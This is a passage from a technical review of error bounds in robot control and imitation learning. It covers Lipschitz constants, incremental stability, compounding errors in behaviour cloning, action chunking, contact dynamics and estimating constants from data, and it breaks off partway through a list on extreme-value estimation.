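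Control papers often call the step from recursion to sum the discrete Grönwall inequality. *Nonlinear Density-Driven Optimal Control (D2OC) for Multi-Agent Spatial Coverage* (2026) uses it to extend a one-step error bound over a planning horizon, and assumes that the nominal trajectory stays in the neighbourhood where the Lipschitz bound holds.

### Feedback that the constants cannot see

So far the thrust error has been the same whatever the drone did. Now give the drone a controller that measures its speed and adds 4 N of thrust for every metre per second it is too slow. If the motors still deliver 3 N too little and the speed error is e, the next speed error is

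e + 0.05 (3 − 4e) = 0.8e + 0.15.

This settles at 0.75 m/s and stays there.

Lipschitz constants alone give a loose bound on this error because they measure the size of a reaction but not its direction. The speed error carries over with factor 1, the controller reacts to it with constant 4, and the action constant is 0.05, so the combined constant is 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2. After 29 steps, the bound is 148 m/s. A controller with the sign reversed, which cuts the thrust when the drone is too slow, has the same constant of 4, and its error does reach 148 m/s.

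This can mislead, because a growing upper bound is not evidence that the error grows. *SegDiff* (2026), which splits a robot's motion into segments between key poses, combines the constants of the dynamics and the policy in the same way in its analysis of imitation learning. It concludes that errors grow exponentially when the combined constant exceeds 1, and argues that its own method slows the growth because the state constant alone is smaller. The same comparison would favor flying the drone without feedback, since the constant is 1 without feedback and 1.2 with it, but the drone's speed error after 29 steps is 4.35 m/s without feedback and 0.75 m/s with it.

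One remedy is to compute the constant of the dynamics and controller together, which for the speed error is 0.8. In more dimensions, the resulting bound can still keep growing when the actual error settles. Under speed feedback alone, the drone's height error keeps growing. If the controller also adds 4 N for every metre the drone is too low, the speed error goes to zero and the height error settles at 0.75 m. But the combined system has a Euclidean state constant of 1.034, because some error vectors get slightly longer in a single step before they shrink. The geometric sum therefore exceeds 3,000 after 200 steps.

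What we want is a condition that tolerates brief growth as long as errors fade in the end. Incremental stability is such a condition. Compare two trajectories of the same system, s(t) and s̃(t), with actions a(k) and ã(k). The system is exponentially incrementally input-to-state stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, for all starting states and actions,

‖s(t) − s̃(t)‖ ≤ C ρᵗ ‖s(0) − s̃(0)‖ + C Σ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ ‖a(k) − ã(k)‖,

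where the sum runs over the steps k = 0, …, t − 1. An initial difference fades like ρᵗ, and so does the effect of each past action difference. If the actions never differ by more than ε and the trajectories start together, the states never differ by more than Cε/(1 − ρ). For the drone with height and speed feedback, C = 2.3 and ρ = 0.95 work. Since thrust enters with a factor of 0.05, the bound is 2.3 × 0.15/0.05 = 6.9 at all times. That is still well above the true error, but it no longer grows.

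The condition can apply to the dynamics alone (open loop) or to the dynamics together with a controller (closed loop). In the closed-loop case, the actions in the formula are deviations from what the controller would have done. The condition can also be local. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) assumes it only for deviations up to a limit η, which plays the same role as the local radius r.

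### A small error on the expert's path is not enough

Suppose a learned policy imitates an expert controller whose closed loop is incrementally stable. If their actions differ by at most ε at every state the learned policy visits, the state error is at most Cε/(1 − ρ). But behaviour cloning, which fits a policy to recorded state-action pairs, measures the difference only at states the expert visited.

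In the example of the drone with speed feedback, three imitators that are all off by 3 N at the planned speed look equally good on recordings in which the drone never leaves that speed. Over many steps, however, their speed errors differ. The first imitator reacts to speed errors with a gain of 3 instead of the expert's 4, and its error settles at 1 m/s. The second does not react to speed errors, and its error grows by 0.15 m/s per step. The third has a gain of −1, so its error grows at each step by 0.15 m/s plus 5% of its current value, and reaches 9.35 m/s after 29 steps.

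We can close the gap by also limiting how fast the policy error changes. Let λ be a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the two policies, and let D be the largest state error so far. The action error at the states actually visited is at most ε + λD, so D ≤ C(ε + λD)/(1 − ρ). If Cλ < 1 − ρ, this rearranges to

D ≤ Cε/(1 − ρ − Cλ),

which does not depend on the number of steps. For the imitator with gain 3, λ is 1 and the same argument with the drone's numbers gives exactly 1 m/s. For the one that does not react, λ is 4 and there is no bound. *TaSIL* (2022), short for Taylor series imitation learning, trained policies along these lines by penalizing differences in the derivatives of the two policies as well as in their actions. It improved several imitation methods on simulated locomotion tasks.

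### Stable systems in which imitation still fails

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that if λ is not controlled, the error can grow exponentially even when the task looks harmless. In their setting, a deterministic expert controls a system whose dynamics the learner does not know. The learner receives n demonstrations of H steps each and must return a policy without interacting with the system or asking the expert for more demonstrations. The dynamics and the expert are both smooth and Lipschitz, and the system is incrementally stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

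The theorem concerns what the paper calls simple policies. Their average action is a smooth function of the current state, and any randomness is the same in every state. This covers deterministic networks with smooth activations and the common practice of adding Gaussian noise of fixed size. There are families of tasks in which some learner can bring the error on the expert's own states down to a small number εₙ, which shrinks as n grows. But for every learner that returns simple policies, some task in the family leads to an expected extra cost of at least

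C₂ min{1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²)},

where L and M limit the slope and curvature of the learned policy and C₂ doesn't depend on n or H. (The 1.05 has nothing to do with the drone.) At 200 steps the factor 1.05ᴴ is about 17,000. The theorem does not depend on how the learner uses the demonstrations, so offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction cannot avoid it either.

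The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the learner can't tell apart. For one choice of the paper's parameter, they are

System 1: x′ = 1.4x + 0.6y + a₁, y′ = −0.6x + 0.2y + a₂

System 2: x′ = −0.9x + 0.6y + a₁, y′ = 0.2y + a₂

Without any action, both systems return to zero. System 1 does so only because of its cross terms. A positive x pushes y down, and a negative y then pulls x back. Each system has an expert that takes any state to x′ = 0 and y′ = 0.2y in one step. When x is zero, both experts choose a₁ = −0.6y and a₂ = 0, and both systems respond identically. The demonstrations near zero all have x = 0, so one cannot tell from them which system it is or how its expert reacts to x.

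A learner that copies −0.6y removes the cross term that kept x from growing. If it responds to x with a₁ = cx for some c, then x is multiplied at each step by 1.4 + c in system 1 and by c − 0.9 in system 2. These factors differ by 2.3, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more. In that system, an x that starts at 0.001 exceeds 1 in absolute value after 50 steps. Doing nothing would stabilize both systems, but it would not imitate the expert.

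Something must first push x away from zero, so Simchowitz and colleagues start half of the trajectories in a separate region, where the learner can only approximate the expert's nonlinear action. From there, the expert lands exactly on x = 0 and the imitator lands slightly beside it. Smoothness matters because any smooth policy is almost linear near zero and so must use some fixed c. A learner who knew the dynamics could discard the policies that destabilize them.

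Policies that are not simple can escape this construction. Suppose x doubles at every step, with a sign that the learner doesn't know, so x′ is either 2x + a or −2x + a. A policy that alternates between a = −2x and a = 2x brings x to zero within two steps, because one of the two must be right. The wrong one quadruples the error, but only once. Choosing between them by coin toss also usually works, but the error becomes very large in the rare runs with several wrong tosses in a row.

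Such tricks do not help in general when the dynamics are unstable without the expert. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound of C₂ min{2ᴴ εₙ, 1} in that case for every learner, including those whose policies are random, discontinuous or dependent on the whole history. The bound requires H ≤ ½ exp(d/8), where d is the dimension of the state, so it covers a task of 100 steps only if the state has at least 43 dimensions.

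They also tested common methods on the stable construction, measuring how far the policy strayed in the direction that the expert keeps at zero. With plain behaviour cloning, the error during execution rose as training continued, while the validation loss fell. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random sample, strayed less, and less still when it executed 4 or 8 actions at a time without observing the state in between. Random actions strayed less than every learned policy, because the system is stable and noise doesn't react to x. The tasks were built to be hard, so these rankings are weak evidence of how often ordinary robot tasks behave this way.

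### Why executing actions in chunks can help

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and execute several before observing the state again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a common explanation for why this works, which is that the policy makes fewer decisions and so has fewer chances to compound its errors. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) give a different explanation, that the policy cannot react to the state while a chunk runs and so cannot destabilize a system that is stable on its own.

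Their argument treats a chunk as the output of an internal simulation. From the current state, the policy imagines the coming states and chooses an action for each. Assume that this imagined closed loop and the real open-loop dynamics are both incrementally stable with constants C and ρ, and that the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π. Start two chunks of length h from states a distance e apart. The imagined states approach each other, so the actions at step k (counting from zero) differ by at most L_π C ρᵏ e. Putting these differences into the stability bound for the real system, we find that the states at the end of the chunk differ by at most

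(C ρʰ + C² L_π h ρʰ⁻¹) e.

For C = 1, ρ = 0.5 and L_π = 1, the factor is 1.5 for single actions, 0.875 for chunks of three and 0.07 for chunks of eight. Once it is below 1, errors shrink from chunk to chunk, even if the imagined dynamics don't resemble the real ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that with long enough chunks, the total squared trajectory error is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, for any horizon. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with C and L_π.

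One test of this used a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool and the policy has access to the full state. Executing longer chunks of actions sharply raised the success rate, while predicting long sequences and executing only the first action did not have the same effect. The policy's actions were target positions for the hand, and a built-in controller tracked those targets, so the combined system of arm and controller was stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

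There is little evidence so far that real tasks meet the stability assumption. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) perturbed chunked imitation policies at individual states and followed the error, both with the chunk continuing and with replanning. Few states could be confidently classed as stable, and amplification was common among those where the measurement was precise enough to tell. The measured rate also depended on the length of the window, because longer windows include the levelling off after the initial growth. A single pair C and ρ may therefore describe a whole task poorly, even where chunking improves success for other reasons.

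### Collecting demonstrations that show how to recover

The demonstrations in the two-system construction lack the information the learner needs, so another remedy is to collect different data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that with plain behaviour cloning, the execution error grows at most linearly with H if the expert's states are spread out smoothly in all directions and the training error is already small. The result also requires the expert's closed loop to be stable, but the dynamics alone need not be.

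A good expert rarely produces such data, because it stays on its path. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations, and record the actions the expert intended. The noise affects the state through the actions, as a learned policy's errors do, so the data cover the directions in which errors grow fastest. If the dynamics and policies are smooth and the expert's closed loop is stable, the trajectory error is at most proportional to the training error times the number of steps. The lower bound for unstable dynamics applies to demonstrations without noise, so it doesn't contradict this result.

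On HalfCheetah, using the noisy actions as training labels was catastrophic, while using the clean ones improved performance. Some demonstrations also have to be free of noise. If all of them are noisy, the training data contains only paths that have drifted from the expert's, and the paper proves that an error can then remain no matter how well the policy fits the data.

An older method, DAgger, runs the learned policy, gets the expert's action for each state it reached, and retrains. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, adding noise once did about as well as repeatedly consulting the expert. *Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) finds the same contrast in a very different system, a model of charged particles in an electric field. Errors can grow exponentially when the learner trains only on the expert's trajectory, but training on the learner's own trajectories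 gives a polynomial bound if the learned control field is Lipschitz in space.

### Training on how the action changes

Recordings also contain information that behaviour cloning normally ignores, namely how the expert's action changes from one step to the next. *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* adds this to the training loss. If the state changes by Δs in one step of the recording and the action by Δa, the loss for a deterministic policy π is

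‖π(s) − a‖² + ‖∇π(s) Δs − Δa‖²,

where ∇π is the Jacobian of the policy. This is easier to compute than TaSIL's loss, because it needs no derivatives of the expert.

The paper proves two bounds in continuous time. Along the expert's path, the policy error at time t is at most its initial value plus t times the largest mismatch in the rate of change of the action. The state error is then at most

(L_a/β)(e^(βt) − 1) × (largest policy error on the expert's path),

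where e is the base of the natural logarithm and β is a growth rate for the policy and dynamics together. This is the continuous counterpart of the geometric sum. The new loss tightens the last factor, while for positive β the exponential in front of it remains.

In practice the gain can be large when data are scarce. With 10,000 recorded steps of expert behaviour, the extra term raised the normalized score of a deterministic policy from 26.7 to 91.1 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and from 21.5 to 67.3 on a one-legged hopper. On HalfCheetah the score rose only from 2.4 to 5.7.

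The second term constrains the Jacobian only in the direction the expert was moving, but the bound with λ requires the policies to match in every direction the robot might stray. In the two-system construction, the experts near zero move along the y axis, so changes in their actions contain no information about how to react to x. The lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues therefore also applies to this method whenever it returns a smooth deterministic policy trained only on demonstrations.

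## When do contact and other features of real robots break the assumption?

A robot sends a ball at speed v towards a wall 0.05 m away, and we observe the ball 0.1 s later. The ball moves at constant speed until it hits the wall, then rebounds at 0.8 times its arrival speed (a coefficient of restitution of 0.8). The action is v, and the state is the ball's position and velocity, with the direction towards the wall as positive.

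At launch speeds v below 0.5 m/s, the ball has not yet reached the wall, so its position is 0.1v and its velocity is v. Above 0.5 m/s, it has already bounced, so its position is 0.09 − 0.08v and its velocity is −0.8v. Both position formulas give 0.05 m at v = 0.5 m/s, so the position has a corner there but is Lipschitz with constant 0.1. The velocity jumps from 0.5 to −0.4 m/s, so no Lipschitz constant holds for it across that launch speed. The ratio of velocity change to launch speed change is about 45 for launch speeds of 0.49 and 0.51 m/s, and about 450 for 0.499 and 0.501 m/s.

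The faster ball of the first pair bounces after 98 ms and the slower one after 102 ms. Their velocities differ by about 0.9 m/s during the 4 ms between the bounces and by 0.016 m/s afterwards. Bringing the launch speeds closer together shortens this period but does not reduce the velocity difference during it. Observing the ball at a different time only changes the launch speed at which the jump occurs. *Piecewise-differentiable trajectory outcomes in mechanical systems subject to unilateral constraints* (Pace and Burden, 2016) gives conditions under which the state at a fixed time depends continuously on the initial state, provided that no impact happens at exactly that time.

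With a gripper, a small change in position can cause a large gap in outcome. Suppose a gripper closes on a small block and lifts it 30 cm, but misses the block if it is more than 2 cm off-centre. Increasing the offset by 2 mm, from 1.9 cm to 2.1 cm, then leaves the block on the table instead of 30 cm above it. If the arm then moves to a shelf a metre away, the gap grows to a metre. Zhang, Huang and Du (2026), in *World Action Planner*, a system that searches for robot actions with a learned model, observe that success is often concentrated around a small set of feasible poses. In their error analysis, they assume that value varies regularly among nearby actions, but this is false at the boundary between catching and missing if a miss ruins the task.

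The one-step bound still holds away from these edges. If the plan puts the gripper 0.5 cm off-centre, the local radius r is 1.5 cm. But no single Lipschitz constant works for a region that contains the edge.

### Grazing and simultaneous impacts

An outcome can be continuous but have no Lipschitz constant, like √|a| near zero. Pace and Burden give the example of a mass thrown straight up towards a ceiling. If it only just reaches the ceiling, the time of impact depends on the square root of the initial condition.

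Suppose the ceiling is 1 m up and the restitution is 0.8. A mass launched at 4.43 m/s reaches the ceiling with zero speed. If it is launched 0.01 m/s faster, it hits the ceiling and comes down 0.53 m/s faster than in the first launch. If it is launched only 0.0001 m/s faster, it comes down 0.053 m/s faster. Making the error in launch speed a hundred times smaller therefore makes the change in outcome only ten times smaller.

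Two simultaneous impacts can cause a lasting jump. In a model of a trotting robot with rigid legs, which Pace and Burden adapt from earlier work, the body stops rotating if two legs touch down at exactly the same time. If either leg lands even slightly earlier, the body keeps rotating at a speed that does not shrink to zero as the landings get closer together. The order of impacts matters because each leg's impact changes the other leg's velocity. Decoupling the legs, for example by putting springs between them and the body, restores continuity.

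### Friction, discrete commands and falling objects

A robot pushes a 1 kg block that rests on a table. If sliding friction is as strong as static friction, the block's speed after a 0.05 s step is zero up to some threshold force and then rises by 0.05 m/s per newton, so the graph of speed against force has a corner but no jump. Sliding friction is often weaker, though, and then the speed jumps at the threshold. With coefficients of 0.5 for static and 0.4 for sliding friction, the block breaks loose at 4.9 N and immediately accelerates at 0.98 m/s². The jump in speed after one step is only 0.05 m/s, but if the robot keeps pushing for a second, a block that broke loose is half a metre away from one that did not. Switching between sticking and sliding is called stick-slip.

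Errors in discrete commands such as "open" and "close" can't usefully be treated as small. If a robot closes its gripper when its policy outputs a number above 0.5, the nearby outputs 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite commands. We can handle this by keeping the discrete command fixed, stating L_a for the continuous part of the action, and treating a wrong command as an error beyond the local radius.

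Tipping is different because it causes no jump over a short step. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) show two blocks that land on a corner in almost the same position but fall in opposite directions, because one has its centre of mass slightly to the left of the corner and the other slightly to the right. For a 10 cm cube balanced on an edge, a small tilt grows by a factor of 1.13 in 0.05 s, 82 in 0.5 s and about 13,000 in 1 s. The tilt after 1 s therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant, but an initial tilt of a thousandth of a degree is enough to determine which way the cube falls. If one step of f covers a whole placement, as with the cup at the table edge, tipping looks like a jump.

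Actuator saturation preserves Lipschitz continuity. If the drone's motors deliver at most 30 N, commands of 34 and 40 N have the same outcome. Limiting commands never increases the distance between them, so L_a stays at 0.05 when the action is the command. But saturation does break invertibility, because the lower bound ℓ drops to zero and the command can no longer be determined from the outcome.

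### Stiff contact

A real wall deforms a little, so the ball's velocity changes over a short time and f is Lipschitz again. Suppose contact lasts 1 ms. A ball launched at 0.5 m/s is just touching the wall when we observe it, while one launched at 0.505 m/s is just leaving. Their velocities are 0.5 and −0.404 m/s, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 179. With that constant, an error of 0.01 m/s in launch speed gives a correct but useless bound of 1.8 m/s, twice the size of the original jump.

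Simulators have a similar problem. Bianchini, Halm and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions*, study a mass that falls to the ground and stops. In a standard rigid-body simulation with time step Δt, the Lipschitz constant of the next velocity with respect to the ground's height is 1/Δt. With a step of 5 ms it is 200, so raising the ground by a millimetre can change the next velocity by 0.2 m/s. Shorter steps make the simulation more accurate but increase the constant. The constant is the same for the mass's own height, so the geometric sum grows by a factor of at least 200 per step, even though the mass comes to rest.

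Stiffness also makes the dynamics harder to learn. Parmar and colleagues simulated a 10 cm cube tumbling onto the ground at three levels of stiffness and trained networks to predict its velocity, tuning them separately for each level. With plenty of data, both the training error beyond the exact simulator's and the gap between training and test error were nearly ten times as large for the hardest contact as for the softest. Over 50 steps, the hard-contact networks trained on 5,000 trajectories predicted worse than the soft-contact networks trained on 50. Even the "hard" ground let the cube sink in 12 mm, so real objects are stiffer than anything in the test.

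Newer models leave the network less to learn about contact. *Neural Robot Dynamics* (2025) computes collisions geometrically and learns the robot's response to them. It reports that one such network could predict a double pendulum swinging freely, sliding along the ground or stopping against it. *FlashNeRD* (Ataei, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to predefined contact points. A planner using this model got a robot onto all six test platforms, while the fixed-contact version succeeded on one. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) gives the network explicit information about contact, which reduced prediction errors in simulated and real manipulation. For stick-slip, *A mixed leading variable physics-informed neural network for nonsmooth dynamics simulation* (2026) builds the laws of contact and friction into the training loss and has the network output contact forces and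 friction margins as well as accelerations.

Better predictions can reduce the realization error δ, but they do not change L_a.

### Making the robot softer

Softer hardware can reduce L_a itself. If a rubber pad on the wall extends the contact from 1 to 10 ms, the minimum constant for the ball falls from 179 to 17.

Impedance control has a similar effect without new hardware. The motors imitate a spring between the commanded position and the actual one. If the hand is pressing against a table, a 1 cm error in the command changes the force by 200 N when the spring's stiffness is 20,000 N/m, but by 2 N when it is 200 N/m. The softer spring sags by 4.9 cm under a 1 kg tool unless the controller compensates for the weight. *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (Li and Chou, 2026) gives the example of a spring-like pusher with an object in front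 of it. The object stays still until the command brings the pusher into contact with it, and then moves further as the command increases, so the map from command to object position has a corner but no jump.

A low-level tracking controller also makes the outcome less sensitive to the command. A constant torque error keeps accelerating an arm, but a 1 mm error in a commanded hand position leaves the hand about 1 mm off once the controller has settled. However, the controller introduces the tracking lag described earlier, and it stabilizes only the robot, so the gripper can still miss the block.

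Impacts can also disrupt the tracking controller. If the real velocity jumps earlier or later than the planned velocity, the difference between them is briefly large and the controller responds with a spike in force. *Robot Control for Simultaneous Impact Tasks through Time-Invariant Reference Spreading* (2022) uses separate references for before and after the impact, and the controller switches between them when it detects the impact rather than at the planned time. *Impact-Aware Control using Time-Invariant Reference Spreading* (2024) adds a mode for the period when contact is only partly established, because impacts planned for the same moment never coincide exactly, and tests the method in 600 experiments with real robots. The method needs an impact detector and a model that predicts the velocity after impact.

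### Smoothing the model

Planners often use derivatives, but derivatives through stiff contact are often noisy or even have the wrong sign (*Ostrich*, 2026). Many planners therefore use a model in which contact forces build up gradually. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) uses a model in which forces begin shortly before the objects touch, and a parameter controls how close the model is to hard contact. The method also averages derivatives over small random disturbances, but it still needs a continuous model because such averages generally cannot recover the effect of a true jump.

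With a smoothed model, Moore and colleagues raised their legged robot's success rate from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5 in some of the tasks on which standard networks failed. They also found that their learned models' errors were heavy-tailed, with occasional large ones around contacts, so the average error is a poor guide to the worst δ.

To use a smoothed model in a guarantee about the robot, we need a bound on the error that smoothing introduces. Consider a hand that follows its commanded height u until it meets a table at height zero, so that its true height is max(0, u). A smoothed version is

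(u + √(u² + 4κ))/2,

where κ sets the amount of smoothing. With κ = 0.0001 m² and a command of u = 0, the modelled hand hovers 1 cm above the table because the smoothed contact force acts at a distance.

Li and Chou prove that the error depends on how sensitive the smoothed contact force is to κ. For the hand, their correction is κ/√(u² + 4κ), which is 0.5 cm at u = 0. They show that the true height is between one and two corrections below the modelled height, which here means between 0 and 0.5 cm. The true height is in fact 0, the lower end of that range. Their planner propagates these ranges through time and chooses a trajectory and feedback that keep every state in the range within the constraints.

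In 1,000 simulated trials in which two arms moved a bucket, the method never violated a constraint, while a planner that limited its steps by a rule of thumb did so in 3.1% of runs. The method's average position error at the goal was only slightly smaller, 14.5 cm compared with 15.2 cm. On two real arms, the bucket stayed largely within the predicted range, apart from measurement noise.

The guarantee applies to the unsmoothed contact model, which neglects velocities and assumes that mass, friction and shape are known exactly. The theorem also assumes that separate contacts do not affect each other, though Li and Chou found numerically that a weaker condition was enough in the bucket task. Their calculation leaves out the error from linearizing the dynamics around the plan and any smoothing of the objects' corners. In a task where they needed to smooth a box's corners, the box left the predicted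 range.

### A separate constant for each contact mode

A contact mode is the set of contacts that are active at a given moment. Pace and Burden restate the result that the outcome is differentiable in the initial state as long as the sequence of modes stays the same and nothing grazes. We can therefore give each sequence its own Lipschitz constant. For the ball's velocity, the constant is 1 if the ball has not bounced and 0.8 if it has. A planned speed of 0.4 m/s is 0.1 m/s below the speed at which the sequence changes, so the constant 1 is valid for errors up to r = 0.1 m/s.

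The margin r must also cover every other uncertainty that moves the switch. If the wall is 1 mm closer than expected, the switch moves from 0.5 to 0.49 m/s, and r shrinks to 0.09 m/s. Checking the state at a different time sometimes increases the margin. A planned speed of 0.5 m/s has no margin at 0.1 s, but by 0.12 s every ball faster than 0.417 m/s has bounced, so r is about 0.083 m/s.

Aiming the gripper at the centre of the block gives the largest possible radius, 2 cm. If the action error can exceed that, the robot needs a more accurate policy, a wider gripper or a way to try again.

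This approach gets harder as the number of contacts grows. A robot with four feet has 2⁴ = 16 modes if each foot is either on or off the ground, and 3⁴ = 81 if we also distinguish sticking from sliding. A plan that makes contact must also switch modes, and the Lipschitz constants for the modes before and after the switch do not bound the difference between a robot that has switched and one that has not.

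### Distances that tolerate small timing differences

If a brief mismatch around an impact is harmless, we can change how we measure the state error. Control theorists call this mismatch the peaking phenomenon. *Distance function design and Lyapunov techniques for the stability of hybrid trajectories* (Biemond, Heemels and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a ball that a controller steers towards the path of another bouncing ball. The two balls' bounce times converge, but the Euclidean distance between their states still peaks at each bounce.

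They propose a distance that is zero when two states are equal or when impacts would take them to the same state. This distance does converge to zero in their example, but it can violate the triangle inequality, which the derivation of the one-step bound uses. For example, when an impact has several possible outcomes, one state can be at distance zero from two outcomes that are far apart.

*Metrization and Simulation of Controlled Hybrid Systems* (Burden, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) constructs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. It treats the states just before and just after an impact as the same point. The distance between two states is then the length of the shortest path between them, where moving between the pre-impact and post-impact states adds no length. The construction requires, among other things, that the state just after an impact depend continuously on the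 state just before it.

For the balls launched at 0.49 and 0.51 m/s, the Euclidean distance after 0.1 s is about 0.9, mostly because their velocities differ. Under the new distance, we can move the slower ball's state 1 mm to the wall, switch its velocity from 0.49 to −0.392 m/s without adding to the path's length, and continue to the faster ball's state. The path has length 0.017, which is comparable to the difference in launch speed.

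Bianchini and colleagues use a related idea, graph distance, to judge learned models. It measures how far a data point is from the model's nearest input-output pair, so it allows for small errors in the input as well as the output. By this measure, a model that predicts the ball's bounce at a launch speed of 0.501 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s is only slightly wrong, even though its predicted velocity is off by 0.9 m/s for launch speeds between the two.

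These distances are unsuitable when the velocity at every instant matters, for example because someone may be standing in the ball's path. Biemond and colleagues show that if their distance is below ε and one of the states is more than ε away from every state just before or after an impact, the ordinary Euclidean error is at most √2 ε. For the gripper, neither distance helps, because no impact takes the caught block and the missed block to the same state.

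## Where does the Lipschitz constant come from, and can it be trusted?

Every bound so far takes L_a and L_s as given. If either is too small, the robot can end up farther from the prediction than the bound allows, and we won't be able to tell from the calculation. We can trust a constant more if we know the robot's equations, because we can then prove that it holds. From recorded data alone, we can only estimate it.

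### Calculating the constant from known equations

For the drone, we found the largest norm of the Jacobian by hand. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity*, recall that on an open convex set this maximum equals the smallest Lipschitz constant, so the method doesn't overestimate the constant if we find the maximum exactly. The result extends to functions with corners if we also include the slopes on both sides of each corner and all the slopes between them.

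When the equations are too long to search by hand, a computer can find a Lipschitz constant with interval arithmetic, which replaces each variable with an interval and makes each operation return an interval containing every possible result. Kearfott, who extended the method to functions with corners, requires an interval version of the Jacobian to contain, for any two points in the region, a matrix that maps the difference between the points exactly to the difference between their outputs. The largest norm among the matrices in this interval Jacobian is therefore a valid Lipschitz constant.

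Computed intervals tend to be too wide. In the drone's Jacobian, the entry 1 − 0.000015 v² never exceeds 1. But a program that computes v² as v times v treats the two factors as independent. For speeds from −25 to 25 m/s, it gets a range from −625 to 625, so the entry appears to reach 1.009. This raises the state constant from 1.05 to about 1.06, which is still safe. Splitting the speed range at zero removes the error, because the program then gets no negative values for v times v on either half.

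Uncertain parameters can be intervals too. If the drone's mass is somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1 kg, L_a is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. But the proof covers only what is in the equations. If they leave out contact between a landing leg and the ground, the constant does not apply to a landing.

### From a differential equation to a time step

A robot's equations usually give the rate of change of the state, ṡ = F(s, a), while its controller holds each action for a time step h. Let L_x and L_u be the Lipschitz constants of F in the state and the action. Start two copies of the robot in the same state, apply a₁ to one and a₂ to the other, and let d(t) be the distance between them. Their rates of change differ by at most L_x d + L_u ‖a₁ − a₂‖, so

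d(t) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ (L_x d(τ) + L_u ‖a₁ − a₂‖) dτ.

By Grönwall's inequality, d can never exceed the solution of the same relation with an equals sign. That solution starts at zero and satisfies y′ = L_x y + L_u ‖a₁ − a₂‖. Solving for y at time h gives

L_a ≤ (L_u/L_x)(e^(L_x h) − 1).

The same argument with equal actions and different starting states gives L_s ≤ e^(L_x h).

For the drone, L_u is 1 and L_x is about 1.02, so a step of 0.05 s gives L_a ≤ 0.0513. The earlier value of 0.05 came from a model that leaves out the height gained during the step, which is 1.25 mm per newton. The new bound accounts for that height gain. For an action held for one second, the bound is 1.74, while the true constant is at most 1.12.

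The bound is much worse for strongly damped systems. Suppose a motor's speed follows v̇ = −50v + a and the controller holds each action for 0.1 s. L_x is 50 and the bound is 2.95, but the true constant is 0.02, because damping makes the difference fade and L_x measures only the strength of the damping, not its sign. A one-sided constant fixes this by keeping the sign. It is a number μ such that (x − y)·(F(x, a) − F(y, a)) ≤ μ ‖x − y‖² for all states x and y in the region. Here μ is −50, and replacing L_x with μ gives exactly the true constant, 0.02.

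The derivation also requires both copies to stay in the region where L_x and L_u are valid throughout the step. In *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism–AI Coupled Dynamical Systems*, Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption for partly learned equations. They add that anyone computing the trajectories with a solver must also check that its steps stay in the region.

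### Estimating the constant from data

Without equations for the dynamics, we can estimate L_a by comparing recorded transitions. Two actions applied in the same state give a slope, ‖s′₁ − s′₂‖ / ‖a₁ − a₂‖. The true L_a is at least as large as every such slope, so the largest one observed is a lower bound on L_a, but bounding the robot's error requires an upper bound.

Suppose the next state is a²/20 for actions between 0 and 10, so the slope never exceeds 1. Now add a triangular bump 0.01 wide and 0.5 high. Its sides have a slope of about 100, but it covers only 0.1% of the range. If we try 1,000 actions chosen uniformly at random, the probability that they all miss the bump is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the data are the same as they would be without the bump, and the largest slope between any two sampled points is at most 1.

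About 4,600 samples would reduce the probability of missing the bump to 1%, but calculating that number requires already knowing the bump's width. A narrow enough bump can fit between the samples in any finite set, and it can be as steep as we like. Keslin (2026) also states in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that data cannot give an upper bound on the constant unless every input has been sampled.

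A common remedy is to multiply the largest slope by a safety factor. In this example the factor would have to be about 100, or about 200 if the bump were half as wide.

Some safety guarantees depend on an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes the constant for the dynamics is known, on the grounds that many methods can estimate it from data. Its guarantee is deterministic only if the estimate is high enough. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) relies on the compactness argument for locally Lipschitz functions, which shows that a constant exists but doesn't give its value.

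Measuring the slope at a single point is weaker still. At every time step, the safety filter in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) approximates each state constant by changing one component of the state very slightly and evaluating the dynamics again, but each measurement can miss steeper slopes nearby.

Noise can instead make the estimate too high. If each speed reading for the drone can be off by 0.01 m/s, two thrusts only 0.01 N apart can appear to have a slope of 2 instead of 0.05. The largest observed slope then can't be relied on as either a lower or an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

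### Extrapolating from the largest slopes

Extreme-value estimation tries to infer the largest possible slope from the pattern of large ones. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, traces the method to a 1996 paper by Wood and Zhang. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* uses the following version:

1. Draw a batch of random pairs of inputs and record the largest slope in the batch.
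2. Repeat this for many batches.
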